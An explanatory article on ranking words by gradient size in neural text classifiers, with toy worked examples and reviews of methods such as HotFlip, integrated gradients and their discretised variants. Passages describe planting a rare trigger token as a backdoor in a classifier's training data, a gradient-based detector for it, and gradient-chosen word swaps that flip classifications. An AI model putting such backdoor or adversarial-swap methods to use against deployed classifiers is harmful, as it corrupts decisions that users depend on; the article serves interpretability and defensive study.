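# Ranking words by gradient size in text classifiers

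## What a word ranking is and where the gradient comes from

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or scripts into malware and harmless code. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a single decision depends on so many learned numbers that nobody can work out the reason for it by inspecting them.

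A word ranking is a partial substitute for such a reason. An analyst scores each word by its importance to the decision, sorts the words by score, and usually highlights the top-ranked ones in colour in the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this a highlight explanation; "feature attribution", "input salience" and "saliency map" are other names for much the same thing. There are several ways to compute the scores, and a popular one uses the gradient, which is closely related to what developers already compute when they train a network.

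### From a review to a probability

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used the short film review "I hate the movie" as a test sentence. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units that the network processes. Here each word is one token, but the tokenizer may split a rarer word into several. An analyst who wants a score for the whole word then has to combine the scores of its pieces. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a work on detecting manipulated text, adds them up.

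Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Raschka points out in a note on embedding layers that the order of these numbers has no geometric meaning, so token 3 need not resemble token 4 more than it resembles token 9,824. A one-hot vector identifies a token without implying an order. It is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else.

The network's first component is the embedding table, which has one row of p numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's one-hot vector by the table gives that token's row, called its embedding, because the zeros cancel the other rows. In practice, programs skip the multiplication and fetch the row directly. Developers either let training set the rows or copy them from an earlier model. The later steps of the network use only the embeddings.

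A toy network with p = 2 and invented numbers illustrates those later steps. It joins the four embeddings into eight input numbers and passes them to two hidden units, A and B. Each unit multiplies every input number by a weight and adds up the products. It outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In this example, A outputs 1.2, and B outputs 0 because its sum is negative. The output layer multiplies A's output by 2 and adds a constant of −0.4, which gives 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 2.0.

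This 2.0 is the logit for the class "negative", the classifier's raw score, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability. For a logit z, the sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 2.0 becomes a probability of 0.88. With more than two classes, each class has its own logit, and the softmax function converts them all into probabilities that add up to one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*).

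### The gradient at one word

A derivative measures how much a small change in one quantity affects another. Jurafsky and Martin work through the example L = c(a + 2b) with a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, which makes L −10. The derivative of L with respect to b is −4, so raising b by 0.01 lowers L by 0.04. A neural network is a long chain of simple steps like these. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing its derivatives, starts at the output and works backward, multiplying the derivatives of the individual steps.

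In training, developers use backpropagation to work out how to change the weights. To rank words, the analyst keeps the weights fixed and carries the calculation back to the embeddings. The word gradient is the resulting list of p derivatives of the logit, one for each number in the word's embedding.

In the toy network, unit B contributes nothing to the gradient because a slight change in the input leaves its output at 0. Unit A contributes its weights for the word multiplied by its output-layer weight of 2. A's weights for the two numbers in the embedding of "hate" are −0.6 and 0.8, so the gradient for that word is (−1.2, 1.6). Raising the second number by 0.01 therefore raises the logit by 0.016.

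| Word | Embedding | Weights in unit A | Word gradient | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| hate | (−0.9, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 |
| the | (0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| movie | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

The last column holds the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Sorting by the norm puts "hate" first and "movie" second, with "I" and "the" tied at the bottom. The ranking doesn't show that the gradients for "hate" and "movie" point in quite different directions.

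Some networks do not support such a ranking. The simplest sentiment classifier with embeddings in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook averages the embeddings before the hidden layer. Every word has the same weight in the average, so all the word gradients are identical and their norms are equal. Analysts mostly work with networks in which word order and context matter. The two most common in this literature are the LSTM, which processes tokens one at a time and keeps a running memory, and BERT, a Google model that processes all tokens together and computes each token's representation using the others.

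An analyst could also take the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. For a two-class classifier, by the chain rule, this multiplies every word gradient by the probability times one minus the probability, here 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. This factor shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident, but it is the same for every word in a text, so the order within that text does not change. Analysts also differ in which class they use. Li and colleagues differentiate the score of the correct class, while Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, differentiate the logit of the class the model predicts, which an analyst can do without knowing the right answer.

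### Too many numbers for a ranking

A text of n words with p-dimensional embeddings has n word gradients of p numbers each, but a ranking needs one number per word. Li and colleagues used 60-dimensional embeddings and kept all 60 numbers for each word. They drew "I hate the movie" as a grid of 4 rows and 60 columns and coloured each cell by the absolute value of its derivative, which made the row for "hate" stand out. This soon becomes impractical for longer texts. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, studied a classifier of IMDB film reviews that takes 500 words with 64 numbers each, so the gradient for a single review has 32,000 entries.

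The method comes from image classifiers, where the difficulty is much smaller. A pixel in a grey image is already a number, its brightness, so each pixel has one derivative, and a positive derivative means that making the pixel slightly brighter raises the logit. An analyst can also use the gradient to change the image, brightening some pixels a little and darkening others. The result is another image, which the analyst can look at and feed back to the classifier.

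The smallest meaningful unit for a word is its whole embedding, not a single number like a pixel's brightness. One entry in the embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name. Melamed and Caruana note that one also cannot explore texts by changing a word in the direction of its gradient, because the shifted vector generally does not correspond to any word. They say analysts usually look at the gradient's norm because its direction is hard to use.

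### What people want from a ranking

Much of the demand for word rankings comes from debugging. A classifier can score well on its test set by relying on what researchers call a shortcut, a token pattern that lets it predict the label without understanding the text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) collects several cases from earlier work. Toxicity classifiers, for instance, rely too heavily on words for social identities, so mentioning a group can push a harmless comment towards "toxic". If identity words top the ranking in many comments, the developer knows what to repair in the data.

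In security, the word ranking can be part of the product. Melamed and Caruana worked with a detector for malicious scripts in PowerShell, a language that both network administrators and attackers use. They want the ranking to mark the harmful part of a script for the person who has to respond. They also want to know whether the detector reacts to what the code does or only to telling variable names, which an attacker can easily change. Das and colleagues look for sabotage of the classifier. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a rare string such as "cf" in the training data so that the classifier assigns any later text containing it to the attacker's chosen class. The defence by Das and colleagues combines gradient norms with another signal from inside the model to locate the planted token.

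All these uses require the ranking to show which words affected the model's output, and these may not be the words a reader would consider important. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* cites studies which found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". If such a classifier is given the review "a poor story, 3 out of 10", the correct ranking has "3", "out", "of" and "10" at the top. That ranking looks rather odd, and most readers would be satisfied with an incorrect one that put "poor" first.

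Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for the two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They consider a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

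Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether a ranking matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the ranking. This rules out the most natural check, reading the highlighted words to see whether they make sense. Researchers have to use indirect tests instead, and six years later Sun still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to pass perfectly, since any explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task than whether it is faithful at all. The question of degree seems more useful for gradient norms too.

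### Other ways to score a word

The most direct alternative to the gradient norm is word deletion. The analyst removes one word at a time, runs the classifier again, and takes the drop in the predicted probability as that word's score. *AISA* (2026), a project on highway construction safety, does this for accident reports.

LIME deletes or masks many random subsets of the words and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. Each word's score is its weight in that model. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's SHAP score is the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added to a group of other words, taken over many possible groups.

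Integrated gradients also uses derivatives, but takes them at many points instead of one. It moves in small steps from an uninformative baseline, such as all-zero embeddings, to the real embeddings and averages each word's gradients along the way. It then multiplies each entry of a word's average gradient by the difference between the real embedding and the baseline in that entry, and sums the products to give the word a signed score.

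These methods need very different amounts of computation. Deleting each word of a 500-word review in turn takes 500 extra runs of the classifier. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* ran LIME with up to 3,000 altered copies of each text, and integrated gradients with 100 or 1,000 steps. A gradient norm takes one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the text, and doesn't require choosing a baseline or masking token.

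In exchange for this saving, the analyst reduces each word's gradient vector to its length, whereas the other methods produce one number per word directly. This discards the vector's direction and leaves open whether the resulting ranking reliably shows which words the classifier used.

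## Why a word cannot be moved along its gradient

Melamed and Caruana say they use the gradient norm because a word cannot follow its gradient to another word. This claim about geometry holds up well in both theory and measurement. Several researchers have still found uses for the gradient's direction that do not require moving a word freely.

### Where the legal inputs are

At each position in a text, a classifier with a vocabulary of V tokens can receive only V different vectors, the rows of its embedding table. BERT has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers each. The network can also process any other list of 768 numbers, but no text produces such a list. Each row lies at some distance from its nearest neighbour, so a step shorter than that distance in any direction reaches no other word.

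Discreteness alone would not matter much. Pixel brightness in a stored image is also discrete, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. But the levels are close together and every combination of them is a valid image, so rounding a shifted image to the nearest levels changes it very little. Embedding rows do not fill a grid like this, and rounding an embedding to the nearest row after a small step returns the original row.

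The first-order estimate may be wrong for a longer step, because it takes the slope at the word's current embedding and extends it in a straight line. In a smooth network, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. In a network whose units output 0 for negative sums, the estimate is exact until a unit switches on or off, and after that it can be badly wrong.

In the toy network from the previous section, the logit for "negative" was 2.0 on "I hate the movie", and the gradient at "hate" was (−1.2, 1.6). Suppose "dislike" has the embedding (−0.7, 0.4), which is (0.2, −0.1) away from "hate". The estimated change is −1.2 × 0.2 + 1.6 × (−0.1) = −0.4, and running the network with "dislike" gives a logit of 1.6, which matches the estimate. Suppose "love" has the embedding (0.9, −0.6). The estimated change is then −3.92, but the true change is only −2.4, provided unit B stays off, because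 unit A's sum turns negative between "hate" and "love" and its output stops at 0.

There is also little reason to trust the network's behaviour between words, because developers train it on texts, which supply only rows of the embedding matrix. These rows are isolated points, so two smooth functions can agree on every legal text and still have different gradients at those texts, as covered in a later section.

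### A case in two dimensions

In another invented example, the word "slow" has the embedding (1, 0), and the gradient of the "negative" logit at that word is (0, 2). The vocabulary contains three other words.

| Replacement for "slow" | Embedding | Move from "slow" | Distance | Cosine with gradient | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
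| sofa | (−1, 0.2) | (−2, 0.2) | 2.01 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| brisk | (0.9, −0.4) | (−0.1, −0.4) | 0.41 | −0.97 | −0.8 |

A step of length 0.1 along the gradient leads to (1, 0.1). The nearest word is still "slow", at a distance of 0.1, while "dull" is 0.28 away, so rounding to the nearest word undoes the step. Beyond a step length of about 0.22, "dull" is the nearest word, but no step of any length along this gradient lands exactly on a word. The line passes closest to "dull" at a step length of 0.3, where it is still 0.2 away.

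The last column gives the dot product of the gradient with the move to each available word. For "dull" that is 0 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This equals the gradient norm times the distance times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the move. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The gradient can therefore rank the three available words even though it leads to none of them. The estimate for "sofa" is less reliable than the one for "dull" because it extends the slope more than five times as far.

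### How rarely a word lies in the gradient's direction

The two-dimensional example understates the problem. With only three candidates, "dull" had a cosine of 0.83 with the gradient. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, almost every direction has no word near it, even with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words.

A simple calculation gives the scale. Suppose the directions from a word to all the others were random. In p dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√p. The largest of V such cosines lies about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero, so the best cosine is about

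√(2 ln V / p).

For V = 30,522 and p = 768 this comes to 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees, so even the best-placed word in the vocabulary would lie almost at right angles to the gradient. Per unit of distance, moving towards that word would raise the logit only 16 per cent as much as moving along the gradient.

A larger vocabulary hardly helps, because the best cosine depends on the logarithm of V. Raising it to 0.5 in 768 dimensions would take more than 10^40 words. Shorter embeddings help more. BERT-tiny, which has the same vocabulary as BERT but only 128 numbers per token, would have a best cosine of about 0.40.

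The figure of 0.16 is a benchmark for unrelated directions, and the value for a particular classifier may differ. Training tends to put words with similar uses near each other, and it also shapes the weights from which the gradient comes, so the embeddings and the gradient could line up better or worse than chance.

The limited direct evidence points the same way. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) shifted the embeddings of a sentence along the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each shift, they found the vocabulary word whose direction had the highest cosine with it. In a model that detects grammatical errors, the best match for the shift of "practise" was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY". In a sentiment classifier, the best match for the shift of the end-of-sentence marker was "Analyze".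 They conclude that the shifts "barely matched" the direction of any existing word. This conclusion rests on a few visualised sentences, and the paper gives no distribution of cosines.

### How far away the other words are

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate, which is never greater than the Euclidean distance.

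| | Closest pair | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest token | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.134 |

Zhang and colleagues needed these numbers for calibration. Their method proves that some feature of a model's behaviour stays the same when every coordinate of the input may shift by up to a small limit, typically 0.001 or 0.002. These limits are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance between the closest pair of tokens, and 1 to 2 per cent of the median distance. With a limit of 0.002, they certified BERT-tiny's output for 95 of 100 inputs from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. No certified region contains a second token, so the guarantees do not cover even one word substitution.

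In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a gradient step turns one token into another, using Meta's language model Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks, four of them classification. They shifted the input embeddings one step along the gradient of the loss, limiting the total length of the shift to 0.1, and then replaced each shifted embedding with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine with it. No tokens changed on any of the tasks, and the original token's cosine was always at least 0.07 higher than that of the next closest token.

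Shifts of this kind can still strongly affect the model. In a separate robustness test by Liu and colleagues, gradient-based shifts of the input embeddings cut a baseline model's average score across the six tasks from 53.2 to 32.3. The check on recovered tokens covered single steps, so it may not carry over exactly to that test. Still, together the results suggest that the gradient's direction has a large effect on the network at points that no text can produce.

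The smallest allowed change to a token is a swap for its nearest neighbour, and the size of that change depends on the token. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) tested such swaps on a BERT classifier trained on IMDB reviews, choosing neighbours by cosine similarity. Punctuation marks and numbers moved least. Rare tokens moved further than common ones, probably because common words more often have a close substitute. The effect of a swap mostly grew through BERT's 12 layers, falling only at the last, so a change that is small in the embedding table may not stay small in later layers.

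Replacing a word with one of its nearest neighbours can also change the meaning substantially. In that model, the nearest neighbours of "ashamed" were "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid". Replacing "ashamed" with "proud", its second-nearest neighbour, would have reversed the sentiment of the sentence.

### Estimating every substitution from one gradient

We can't move a word along its gradient to get another word, but the gradient's direction may still be useful for other purposes.

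*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of replacing one token with another. It represents each token by a one-hot vector, so replacing token a with token b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. The first-order estimate of the change in the output is then the derivative of the output with respect to entry b minus the derivative with respect to entry a.

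In terms of embeddings, the formula becomes simpler still. Raising entry b of the one-hot vector by a small amount adds that fraction of row b to the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to entry b is therefore g · e_b, where g is the word gradient and e_b the embedding of token b. Subtracting the same expression for token a gives

estimated change = g · e_b − g · e_a = g · (e_b − e_a).

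This is the calculation behind the last column of the two-dimensional table. Ebrahimi and colleagues apply it to the loss, but the algebra is the same for a logit. (The term g · e_a, taken alone, is the score known as gradient times input, which belongs to the next section.)

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g at every position. Multiplying these gradients by the embedding table estimates the effect of every possible swap, which is about 15 million substitutions for a 500-token review and BERT's vocabulary. Computing the exact effects would take a forward pass for each substitution.

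The first-order estimate of a swap's effect can be inaccurate, because a swap changes two entries of the one-hot vector by a full unit and the slope may change over that distance. When Ebrahimi and colleagues combine several swaps, they allow for this by recomputing the gradient after each one and adding up the estimates.

Their experiments show that the estimate is informative, at least for characters. They tested a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics from the raw characters. Character changes that they selected with the estimate altered the classifier's decisions much more often than random changes did.

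The evidence for whole words is more modest. They applied the formula to a sentiment classifier and allowed only swaps that would probably keep the meaning. The two words had to be the same part of speech, and their embeddings had to have a cosine above 0.8. Under these and a few further restrictions, one or two swaps changed the classification of only 41 sentences, 2 per cent of those the classifier had got right. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classification of an unfavourable review. The low count reflects the strictness of the conditions more than the accuracy of the estimate, which they did not measure swap by swap.

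For someone trying to understand a classifier, the formula is most useful as a filter, so its estimates only have to be good enough to pick which word swaps to test. For example, an analyst who suspects that a toxicity classifier reacts to the name of a group can estimate the effect of replacing it with the names of other groups, then run the classifier on the few swaps with the largest estimates.

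### Steps towards real words

Sato and colleagues use the gradient's direction differently, by limiting where a step may go. They work on adversarial training, in which developers shift each training input slightly in the direction that most increases the loss and train the classifier to label the shifted input correctly too. For text, this usually means shifting word embeddings along the gradient, and the shifted embeddings don't correspond to any words.

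They fix this by building the shift from directions that lead to other words. For each word in the sentence, they take the vector from its embedding to that of another word k and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction d_k. The shift is a weighted sum of these directions, with each weight proportional to g · d_k, the slope of the loss in that direction. This slope equals the substitution estimate divided by the distance between the two words. In the two-dimensional example, it is 1.66 for "dull" and 0.20 for "sofa", so a distant word no longer scores well merely for being distant. To save time, they consider only the ten nearest neighbours of each word.

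With the restriction, the error rate fell slightly further on four of five text classification datasets. Sato and colleagues had expected the restriction to hurt accuracy because it removes most of the freedom to choose a direction.

| Test error (%) | No shift | Shift along the gradient | Shift towards real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
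| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 |
| RCV1 (news) | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The comparison is not quite even, because the restricted method had a limit of 15 on its weights, while the unrestricted shift had a limit of 5 on its length. Lower test error is also a benefit for training and does not show that the chosen words explain anything. Even a random shift lowered the IMDB error to 6.74. The restricted method's strongest directions made sense to a reader, which is more relevant here. In a positive review, the strongest direction went from "better" to "worse", and in the grammar task it went from "practise" to "play", which was the right correction.

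Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, object that a weighted sum of ten directions leads towards no particular word, and that negative weights push the embedding away from some neighbours. They keep only the neighbour direction with the highest cosine and project the gradient step onto it. They also drop the shifts for words where the step is small. They evaluated the results by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.9. It rose to 122.5 with unrestricted shifts, 123.9 with the method of Sato and colleagues, and only 119.0 with Barham and Feizi's method.

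Neither method reaches a word. In the two-dimensional example, projecting the step of 0.1 onto the direction of "dull" gives about (0.95, 0.07), which still rounds back to "slow". The neighbour can be used to interpret the step, but producing a new text requires a separate decision to replace "slow" with "dull".

### Paths that stay near real words

Integrated gradients has the same problem on a larger scale, because most points on the usual straight line from the baseline to the real embeddings don't correspond to any word. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue that gradients at these points are unreliable because the model never learned to handle such inputs.

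DIG follows a path from the baseline to the text whose points lie close to the embeddings of real words. A word's score is the sum, over the steps of the path, of the gradient at each point times the move to the next point. Each term is a first-order estimate of how much a short move changes the model's output, so the method uses the gradient's direction at every step. If the steps are fine enough, the words' scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and on the baseline, a property called completeness.

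To choose the points, DIG starts at the real word and selects one of its nearest neighbours as an "anchor", a real word that the path will pass close to. Every coordinate has to move from the word's value to the baseline's without turning back, and an anchor rarely satisfies this in all coordinates. DIG therefore adjusts the coordinates that don't, which moves the point slightly off the anchor. It then repeats the search from that anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction, and another picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.

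Sanyal and Ren compared DIG with ordinary integrated gradients on three models and three sets of film reviews. They masked the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores and recorded how far the log-probability of the predicted class fell. For DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, on SST-2, switching to DIG reduced the average distance from the path to the nearest word from 0.344 to about 0.23, and increased the fall in log-probability from 0.95 to as much as 1.26. They report that DIG did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

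It is less clear that closeness to words is the reason. Across the nine combinations, the average correlation between closeness and the masking result was only 0.32. For BERT on SST-2, the version of DIG whose path ran closer to real words did worse than the other. The result that fits this explanation least well comes from a control in which Sanyal and Ren drew the anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, the fall in log-probability was 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients, 0.83 with random anchors and 0.88 for the best version of DIG. They take this as a sign that passing near any word helps, but most of the gain could also come from some other feature of the altered path.

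DIG's paths can also wander, since each anchor depends on the one before. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, first mark evenly spaced points on the straight line and then look for an anchor near each one. With their version, UDIG, the fall in log-probability for DistilBERT on SST-2 was 1.65, against 1.23 for DIG in their runs. But they also changed the baseline from the padding token to the mask token, which BERT-type models learn as a placeholder for a missing word, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the new path from that of the new baseline.

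Bending the path also makes the sums less accurate. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured how far the sum of the scores was from the total that completeness requires. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the median error was 33 per cent with DIG and 25 per cent with UDIG. For BERT on IMDB, it was 110 per cent with DIG and 15 per cent with UDIG. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average error of about 5 per cent for DIG with DistilBERT on SST-2, so the size of the error seems to depend heavily on the settings. An error of 25 per cent is large for a method that appeals partly because its scores should add up exactly to the required total.

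### The nearest neighbour as the smallest step

The remaining option is to replace the infinitesimal step with a finite one. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) study models that an auditor can query but not open, so the auditor cannot compute a gradient. They start with a definition much like that of a gradient, in which the output's sensitivity to a token is the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the token, in the limit as the change in the token shrinks to zero. They point out that this limit does not exist for discrete tokens, so they use the smallest possible change instead, which is to swap the token for its nearest neighbour.

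For each token, the method finds a few nearest neighbours in a separate embedding space and substitutes them one at a time. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the method samples many answers to both the original and the altered prompt, then tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance. The token's score is the average difference over its neighbours. In one illustration, a model's legal advice depended on the name of the person asking, which should not have mattered.

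The substitution makes words harder to compare. A derivative has the same meaning for every word, but nearest neighbours lie at different distances, and Conti and colleagues found larger distances for rarer tokens. Unless the auditor divides by the distance, as in the original definition, rare words will tend to look more important than they are. Even with the division, the result depends on which neighbour the swap uses. For "ashamed", choosing "proud" instead of "embarrassed" could change the result a lot.

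Text is discrete, so an analyst cannot move a word freely along its gradient, but can still use the gradient's direction to compare real words. The substitution estimate does this for the whole vocabulary at once. Melamed and Caruana return to direction later in the same paper, when they compare a word's gradients across retrained copies of a classifier. Any justification for ranking words by the gradient's norm must therefore come from what the norm measures.

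## What the length of a word's gradient measures and what it omits

The gradient norm at a word is the steepest slope of the logit in any direction the word's embedding could move. The slope toward any real substitute can't exceed the norm, even if no word lies in the steepest direction. But the norm leaves out the word's own embedding, and in some classifiers it is the same for every word in the text.

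### The steepest slope in any direction

Let g be the gradient at a word and d a move of its embedding. The first-order estimate of the change in the logit is g · d, which equals the length of g times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so

|g · d| ≤ |g| |d|.

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only if d points along the gradient or directly against it. Dividing both sides by |d| shows that the estimated change per unit of distance can never exceed |g|.

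Replacing one word with another is also a move, so the same limit applies. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient at "slow" was (0, 2), which has a norm of 2. The estimated change per unit of distance is 1.66 for "dull", 0.20 for "sofa" and −1.94 for "brisk". None of these words lies in the gradient's direction from "slow", and all three changes are below the limit of 2 in size.

A small norm therefore means that no word in the vocabulary has a large estimated effect at that position, relative to its distance. A large norm is less informative, because there may be no word near the steepest direction. The ranking can still be useful if the directions to other words are unrelated to the gradient. In that case, the word in BERT's vocabulary whose direction best matches the gradient gets about 16 per cent of the maximum slope, and this fraction is much the same at every position. The root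 mean square slope over random directions in p dimensions is |g|/√p, which is also proportional to the norm. A word with twice the norm then has twice the typical slope and roughly twice the best available one. This is the best case for the norm, and it fails to the extent that gradients line up with real words at some positions and not at others.

*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014) interprets the norm another way, with the top-ranked words being those that need to change least to affect the score most. Tixier (2017) teaches this interpretation to students in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*. It follows from the same inequality. To first order, a word's vector must move at least 1/|g| to raise the logit by 1. In the toy network that classified "I hate the movie", this minimum is 0.5 for "hate", 1.0 for "movie" and 5 for "I" and "the".

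The true effect of a substitution can exceed the largest possible estimate, |g| times the distance between the two embeddings, if the slope gets steeper between them. The true effect is at most that distance times the largest gradient norm on the straight line between the embeddings, but one backward pass gives the norm only at the starting point.

### How the norm became the usual choice

Li and colleagues drew a grid of absolute derivatives, which they got by approximating the class score with a linear function of the embeddings. They showed each entry separately in the grid, but in another experiment with a network that reproduces its input sentence, they averaged the 1,000 numbers for each word.

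The Euclidean norm came soon afterwards. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) credits it to two works from 2016, one of them by Hechtlinger. The norm is now a standard option in software. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, which lets developers inspect language models, offers it alongside gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, according to the tutorial *Salience Maps for Text*.

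Das and colleagues used the gradient norm in their October 2025 backdoor detector. They divide each token's norm by the sentence average, then multiply the result by how much the attention it receives exceeds the sentence average. The sentence's anomaly score is the highest of these products. If the score passes a threshold set on clean text, the detector changes one or two characters in the suspicious token and classifies the sentence again. Dividing by the average norm doesn't change the order of tokens within a sentence, but it makes scores comparable between sentences.

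*Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) argues that such simple scores are practical because they work well enough and take less computation than any other gradient method.

### Six ways to reduce a gradient to one number

Analysts have used several other ways to reduce a word's gradient to a single number, and these can give different results even on a four-word sentence. The table shows the results of six of them on the toy network, where "hate" has the gradient (−1.2, 1.6) and the embedding (−0.9, 0.5).

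| Reduction | Calculation for "hate" | hate | movie | I | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 1.2 + 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean absolute value | (1.2 + 1.6) / 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L2 (Euclidean) norm | √(1.44 + 2.56) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Squared L2 norm | 1.44 + 2.56 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Plain mean | (−1.2 + 1.6) / 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | (−1.2)(−0.9) + 1.6 × 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0 |

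Only the plain mean ranks "movie" above "hate", because the two entries for "hate" are large but have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel. A gradient of (5, −5) would have a plain mean of zero despite a norm of 7.07. The plain mean is proportional to the slope in the direction that raises every entry of the embedding by the same amount, and nothing about words makes that direction special. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) rejects the simple sum because it "does not make much sense" for a gradient vector. People have still used it, and *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists it among the common choices. In tests with planted shortcuts, it did very poorly on BERT.

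*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) also uses the term "mean" for aggregating gradients, which can be confusing because the paper averages absolute values. This average is the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks words in the same order as the L1 norm, and positive and negative components don't cancel.

The steepest-slope argument also applies to the L1 norm if each entry of the embedding may move by at most some small amount. The largest first-order change is then that amount times the L1 norm. If the total Euclidean distance is limited instead, the largest change is that distance times the L2 norm. The two norms can rank words differently. A gradient of (1, 1) is larger than (0, 1.5) by the L1 norm (2 to 1.5) but smaller by the L2 norm (1.41 to 1.5). This seldom matters much in high dimensions. If the 768 entries of a gradient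 follow a bell curve centred on zero, the L1 norm is about 22 times the L2 norm, with little variation from word to word.

Squaring the L2 norm doesn't change the order of single tokens. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) use the square in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, so the words' scores add up to the squared norm of the gradient for the whole text. Squaring can change the order of words when an analyst adds up the scores of a word's pieces. A word in two pieces, each with a norm of 1, outranks a one-piece word with a norm of 1.5 if the analyst adds norms (2 against 1.5), but ranks below it if the analyst adds squares (2 against 2.25).

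Gradient times input is the dot product of a word's gradient and its embedding. It equals the derivative of the logit with respect to the word's own entry in its one-hot vector, so it estimates how much the logit would fall if that entry went from 1 to 0. In the toy network, the four scores add up to 2.4, which is the logit of 2.0 plus the 0.4 that the output layer subtracts. Some analysts drop the sign here too. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the score as the absolute value of the dot product.

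### A classifier in which every word ties

A classifier might compute the logit for "positive" by adding up the embeddings of all the words and taking the dot product of the sum with the weights w = (1, 0.5). Moving any word's embedding by d changes the sum by d and the logit by w · d, so every word in every text has the gradient w.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
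|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | (−2, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1.118 | −2 |
| the | (0.1, 0.3) | (1, 0.5) | 1.118 | 0.25 |

The gradient norm does not rank the words in this example. Gradient times input gives each word's exact contribution to the logit. Deleting "awful" raises the logit by 2, and deleting "the" lowers it by 0.25. We can see how this classifier computes the logit directly from its weights, so we know that gradient times input ranks the words faithfully.

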